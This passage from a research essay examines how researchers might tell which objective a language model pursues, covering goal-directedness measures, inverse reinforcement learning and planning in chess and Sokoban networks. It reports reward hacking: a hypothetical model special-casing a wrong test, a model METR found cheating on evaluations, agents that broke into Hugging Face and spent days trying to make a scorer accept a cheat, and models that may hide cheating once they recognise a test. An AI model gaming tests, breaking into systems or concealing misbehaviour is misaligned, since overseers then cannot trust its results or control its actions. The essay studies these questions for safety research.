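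The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models had to obey a rule while reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most obeyed it less than 10% of the time, although the same models obeyed rules about their final output 38% to 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning cut their success with the reasoning text more than tenfold. This is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the final answer, because training then doesn't reward obedience in the chain of thought. The drop doesn't show that the models plan less, since a model can fail to avoid a word while still working toward a method or an answer that it represented from the start.

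## Can researchers tell which objective a response serves?

Nobody can yet tell with confidence which objective an ordinary reasoning model's response serves. Researchers can test whether a proposed objective predicts the model's responses, but several objectives usually predict the same responses. Finding a plan doesn't settle which objective is right, because the same planned answer can serve several. The most convincing studies of planning are of networks that play games, partly because the rules of a game define success.

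### Three models that write the same program

Suppose developers train a model to write short programs, and they score each program with tests that the model can see. In one task, the model has to write a function that counts the divisors of a number. The tests check that the function returns 4 for 6, 2 for 7 and 3 for 9.

A model that aims to be correct will write the same function as one that aims for the highest score, because the correct function passes the tests. A model that has only learned the habit of editing a program until the tests pass will write it too.

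Suppose somebody mistypes the last test, so that it expects four divisors for 9. The model that aims to be correct writes the right function and fails that test. The other two add a special case that returns 4 for 9. The developers could tell those two apart by announcing that the tests no longer count and that an expert will read the program and set the score.

| Situation | Aims to be correct | Aims for the highest score | Habit of making tests pass |
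|---|---|---|---|
| Tests correct, and they set the score | Right function | Right function | Right function |
| One test wrong, and the tests set the score | Right function | Special case for 9 | Special case for 9 |
| One test wrong, but an expert sets the score | Right function | Right function | Special case for 9 |

More examples of the first situation would not help. Examples of the second help only if the model can detect the mistake. If a hidden answer key wrongly listed 360 as having 20 divisors, a model that aimed for the highest score would still answer 24, because it could not know what the key contained.

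Even the third situation leaves other possibilities open, such as a model that tries to please whoever reads its program. Many reward functions fit any set of choices. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which response is best, and a reward of 1 for exactly what the model wrote and 0 for anything else fits perfectly but explains nothing. The formula for the ideal model under a penalty also makes any trained model ideal for some reward, namely b times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each response's probability. To say anything useful, researchers have to restrict the objectives they consider and then test them in new situations.

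### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In the paper's running example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time.

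To test the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese, they imagine a range of cheese-seeking mice, from hopeless to perfect. Each one picks a direction with probability proportional to

exp(c × expected utility)

where getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If c is zero, the imaginary mouse moves at random, and as c grows it finds the cheese more reliably. Each imaginary mouse is as random as its success rate allows, which keeps further assumptions out of the prediction. The researchers choose the value of c that best predicts the real mouse. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is then

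average log probability of the real choices according to the best imaginary mouse − average log probability according to random guessing

For this mouse, the measure is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. When a system makes several choices, the measure adds up their scores.

The measure can distinguish a goal from a habit, but only in some environments. A mouse that always turns left scores zero for wanting cheese if the cheese is on the left half the time. If the cheese is always on the left, the same mouse scores 0.69 and looks like a perfect cheese-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should still predict behaviour when circumstances change.

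One of their experiments shows how the best-fitting goal can differ from the real reward. In a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal area without stepping off a cliff. The researchers widened the goal area from one square to as many as four and worked out the best way to play each version. As the area grew, the true reward explained the agent's choices less well, because many other ways of playing would also have earned it. The researchers then searched for any reward that fitted the choices and found one that explained them much better, under which only the nearest goal squares earned a reward. The agent always went to those squares because they were closest, although the true reward was the same for the others. Likewise, a reasoning model that always gave the same one of several acceptable proofs would look as if its objective were to produce that particular proof.

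The measure is also hard to apply to language models. If researchers count the text as the outcome, any model that always gives the same response to a prompt gets the maximum value, so they learn very little from the result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system looks at least as directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. Suppose a checker reads only the question and the final answer. A model that pursued the checker's score would then look at least as directed toward producing certain answers to certain questions as toward the score, so the measure alone couldn't show that it was pursuing the score.

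*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a system's behaviour as goal-directed if it is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, meaning ones that give reward in only a few situations. This is easier to compute and may show whether a system pursues some goal, but it doesn't identify the goal.

### Does the model do its best?

A model may fall short of a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

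goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

In one task, a model had to choose two of several blocks to build the tallest tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers first asked it only to find one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The model's score is its improvement over random choice divided by the simulated builder's improvement. For example, if random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated builder reaches 16.8 and the model reaches 16.2, the score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

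Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. On tasks that required measuring, none clearly reached a score of 1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured blocks less often when the heights were part of a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its measured abilities allowed.

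The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a lasting property of each model. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model that stopped measuring to be brief would score low even if it pursued that goal effectively. They couldn't test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

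*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, partly because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. The agent coped well when the researchers transformed a task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal influenced its behaviour. An observer who saw this could easily attribute the wrong goal to the agent.

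### Working backward to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward that would explain a system's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried it on two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They already knew the reward because they had trained the models on it.

1. They took a classifier that detects toxic language and used it as the true reward, so that less toxic text scored higher.
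2. They trained each language model on this reward with reinforcement learning.
3. They paired non-toxic text, which stood for the trained model's behaviour, with toxic text, which stood for the model's behaviour before this training.
4. They looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic text in each pair higher.

The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, like the linear probes for reasoning length.

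The recovered rewards were 84.15% accurate for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger on sentences that people had labelled as toxic or not. Joselowitz and colleagues then used these rewards to train new models. At the smaller size, the recovered reward reduced the chance of a toxic continuation on one benchmark from 12.38% to 6.15%, while the original reward reduced it to 6.71%. The comparison is a much weaker check for the larger model, because the original reward only reduced the rate from 23.65% to 22.16%. The recovered reward reduced it to 22.29%.

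These accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the true reward. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The pairs also made the task easier because the researchers had already sorted the text by toxicity. Almost any method that learned to tell the two groups apart would find something related to toxicity. Discovering from a trained model's ordinary responses that its objective concerned toxicity would be much harder.

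Even in this favourable case, the reward was ambiguous. Of the versions the researchers saved after each of 60 rounds of fitting, eight classified the sentences about equally well but distributed the rewards differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because it offers several plausible readings of what people prefer. But it makes the model's own objective hard to identify, because these versions could disagree once toxicity had to be weighed against something else. For example, one might give a higher reward to a helpful answer containing a rude word, while another might give a higher reward to a polite refusal.

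### Why planted objectives are easier to confirm

Joselowitz and colleagues could check their result because they had chosen the objective, or at least the reward. They knew which property to look for, had examples that differed in it, and could compare the model with an earlier version of it. When an objective arises during ordinary training, researchers have to think of it before they can test for it. They also don't know when to stop looking, because a model may have several objectives, or none that holds from one prompt to the next.

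A method's success rate at finding planted objectives may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers tend to plant objectives they can describe in a sentence, and train them in strongly enough to affect many responses. A natural objective might be a loose mixture of aims that affects responses only in unusual situations.

Training a model on a chosen reward doesn't guarantee that it learns the corresponding objective either. A model rewarded for low toxicity scores might learn to avoid harmful remarks, or only to avoid certain words. Either behavior would earn high rewards on most prompts. To find out which the model had learned, researchers would need prompts where the two behaviors lead to different responses, such as one that invites a cruel remark in polite language.

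### What the evidence looks like in games

Chess is useful for studying planning because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a strong chess program can work out the best sequence of moves, so researchers know what a good plan would contain. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines the network with a search through possible moves, but the researchers switched off the search so that the network had to choose each move in a single pass.

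The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

Jenner and colleagues therefore replaced the hidden state for h4 with one from a slightly altered board while the network was choosing its first move, and measured the effect on its choice. Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing the hidden state for the third move's destination square lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. With few exceptions, other squares had much less effect. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In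 more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the odds enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

The researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, keeping only those that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the puzzle began with a sacrifice. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. The study therefore shows that the network can look ahead in some positions, not that it always does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences of moves, but that this behavior varies a lot with the position.

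*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), another follow-up, argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override the network's look-ahead. If so, the network may represent a winning sequence and still play a different move. Researchers who found only the sequence would correctly describe part of the computation but predict the wrong move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in simulator for trying out moves. The researchers required three kinds of evidence to say that it planned.

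First, the network had to represent future actions. Probes on the hidden state for each square could predict whether the player would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and the direction of each move. They did far better than probes given only the board. Next, the network had to form and evaluate plans. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows linked boxes to targets and extended from both ends until they met. Sometimes the network abandoned a blocked route. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, which gave the network more time to compute.

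Finally, the plans had to affect what the player did. Bush and colleagues designed boards with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's hidden states to represent avoiding the short route and starting along the long one, and counted a success only if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player took the long route | Same test with random vectors | Box took the long route | Same test with random vectors |
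|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated part of the change at every turn, so some of the effect may come from constantly pushing the model away from the short route, as with steering in language models. But the probes showed that the rest of the plan had also changed, including parts of the route the researchers had not touched.

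The experiment also shows that a plan is distinct from an objective, since the player followed a different plan but still put every box on a target. Knowing that it planned the long route would not have been enough to identify its objective. Bush and colleagues could identify it because the game defines a solved puzzle and because they could build boards on which the same end required different moves. The equivalent for a reasoning model would be to find a representation of "the tests pass" or "the answer is true", change it, and see the model choose new steps toward a different end on many kinds of task. None of the experiments on rhymes, tool calls or written reasoning did this.

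### Models that study their scorers

Some recent models behave as though they were pursuing a score. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in a test or breaking its rules instead of solving the task. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

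In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the main motive METR reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

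The agents' behavior looks more like pursuing a score than following a fixed habit. They kept going for days, tried new methods when old ones failed, and looked for information that would be useful only later. A model that had only learned to repeat a few tricks would have been less persistent and flexible.

But habits can be quite general. If a model earned higher scores in training whenever it found out how a program would check its work, it could have learned to investigate checkers routinely. A habit of trying another method when one fails would produce much of the same persistence. The number of agents adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were exchanging messages and a few could have led the rest. The agents' task was also to do well on a test, so an interest in the scorer may have come from the prompt rather than from a lasting objective. METR says that the wording of prompts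 and tasks can affect how often models cheat, which a stable desire for high scores would not obviously explain.

Psychologists have a standard test to separate goals from habits, which Everitt and colleagues mention among their precedents. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food worthless to it, for example by letting it eat its fill. If the animal then presses less, it was pressing for the food, but if it presses as often as before, it was acting from habit. Researchers could similarly make the score worthless by letting a model learn that nobody will record the result, or that a different scorer will now decide, as in the third row of the table about divisors. A model that still investigated the old scorer would be acting from habit, while one that switched to the new scorer would be tracking the score, at least within that task.

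The result would depend on whether the model believed what it had read. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Researchers could not use a clean record alone to distinguish a model that hides its cheating well from one that does not cheat.

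On present evidence, "pursues the score" describes these agents well in the tests where researchers observed them. It describes the underlying models' general objectives less well, because nobody has shown the same preference across ordinary conversations, different scorers and tasks with no score.

### Tracing a whole action

Looking inside the model could help where behaviour is ambiguous. An attribution graph normally starts from one token, but a hidden objective may never produce a token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore propose starting from a whole action, such as a refusal.

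To do this, researchers would use a probe or a difference between averages to find a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the action. They would confirm by steering that the direction affects the action, then build the graph backward from it.

In the divisors example, the action would be adding a special case for 9. If the graph led back to features for the mistaken test and for passing it, that would support the idea that the model was catering to the tests. Features for how someone would set the score would instead favour the idea that the model was aiming for the score itself. Researchers could suppress the features they found and see whether the model wrote the right function instead.

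One graph would still explain only one response. A feature for "score" might be active because the prompt mentions a score, and the graph can't show whether the model would act on that feature elsewhere. To support the claim that a model has a stable objective, researchers would have to show that the same features drive different actions on different tasks, and that suppressing those features changes the actions in the way they would expect if the model had that objective.

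The method also needs models that are capable enough to have such objectives and open enough for outsiders to study. Hanna and Ameisen note that few researchers have traced circuits in open models with more than 8 billion parameters.
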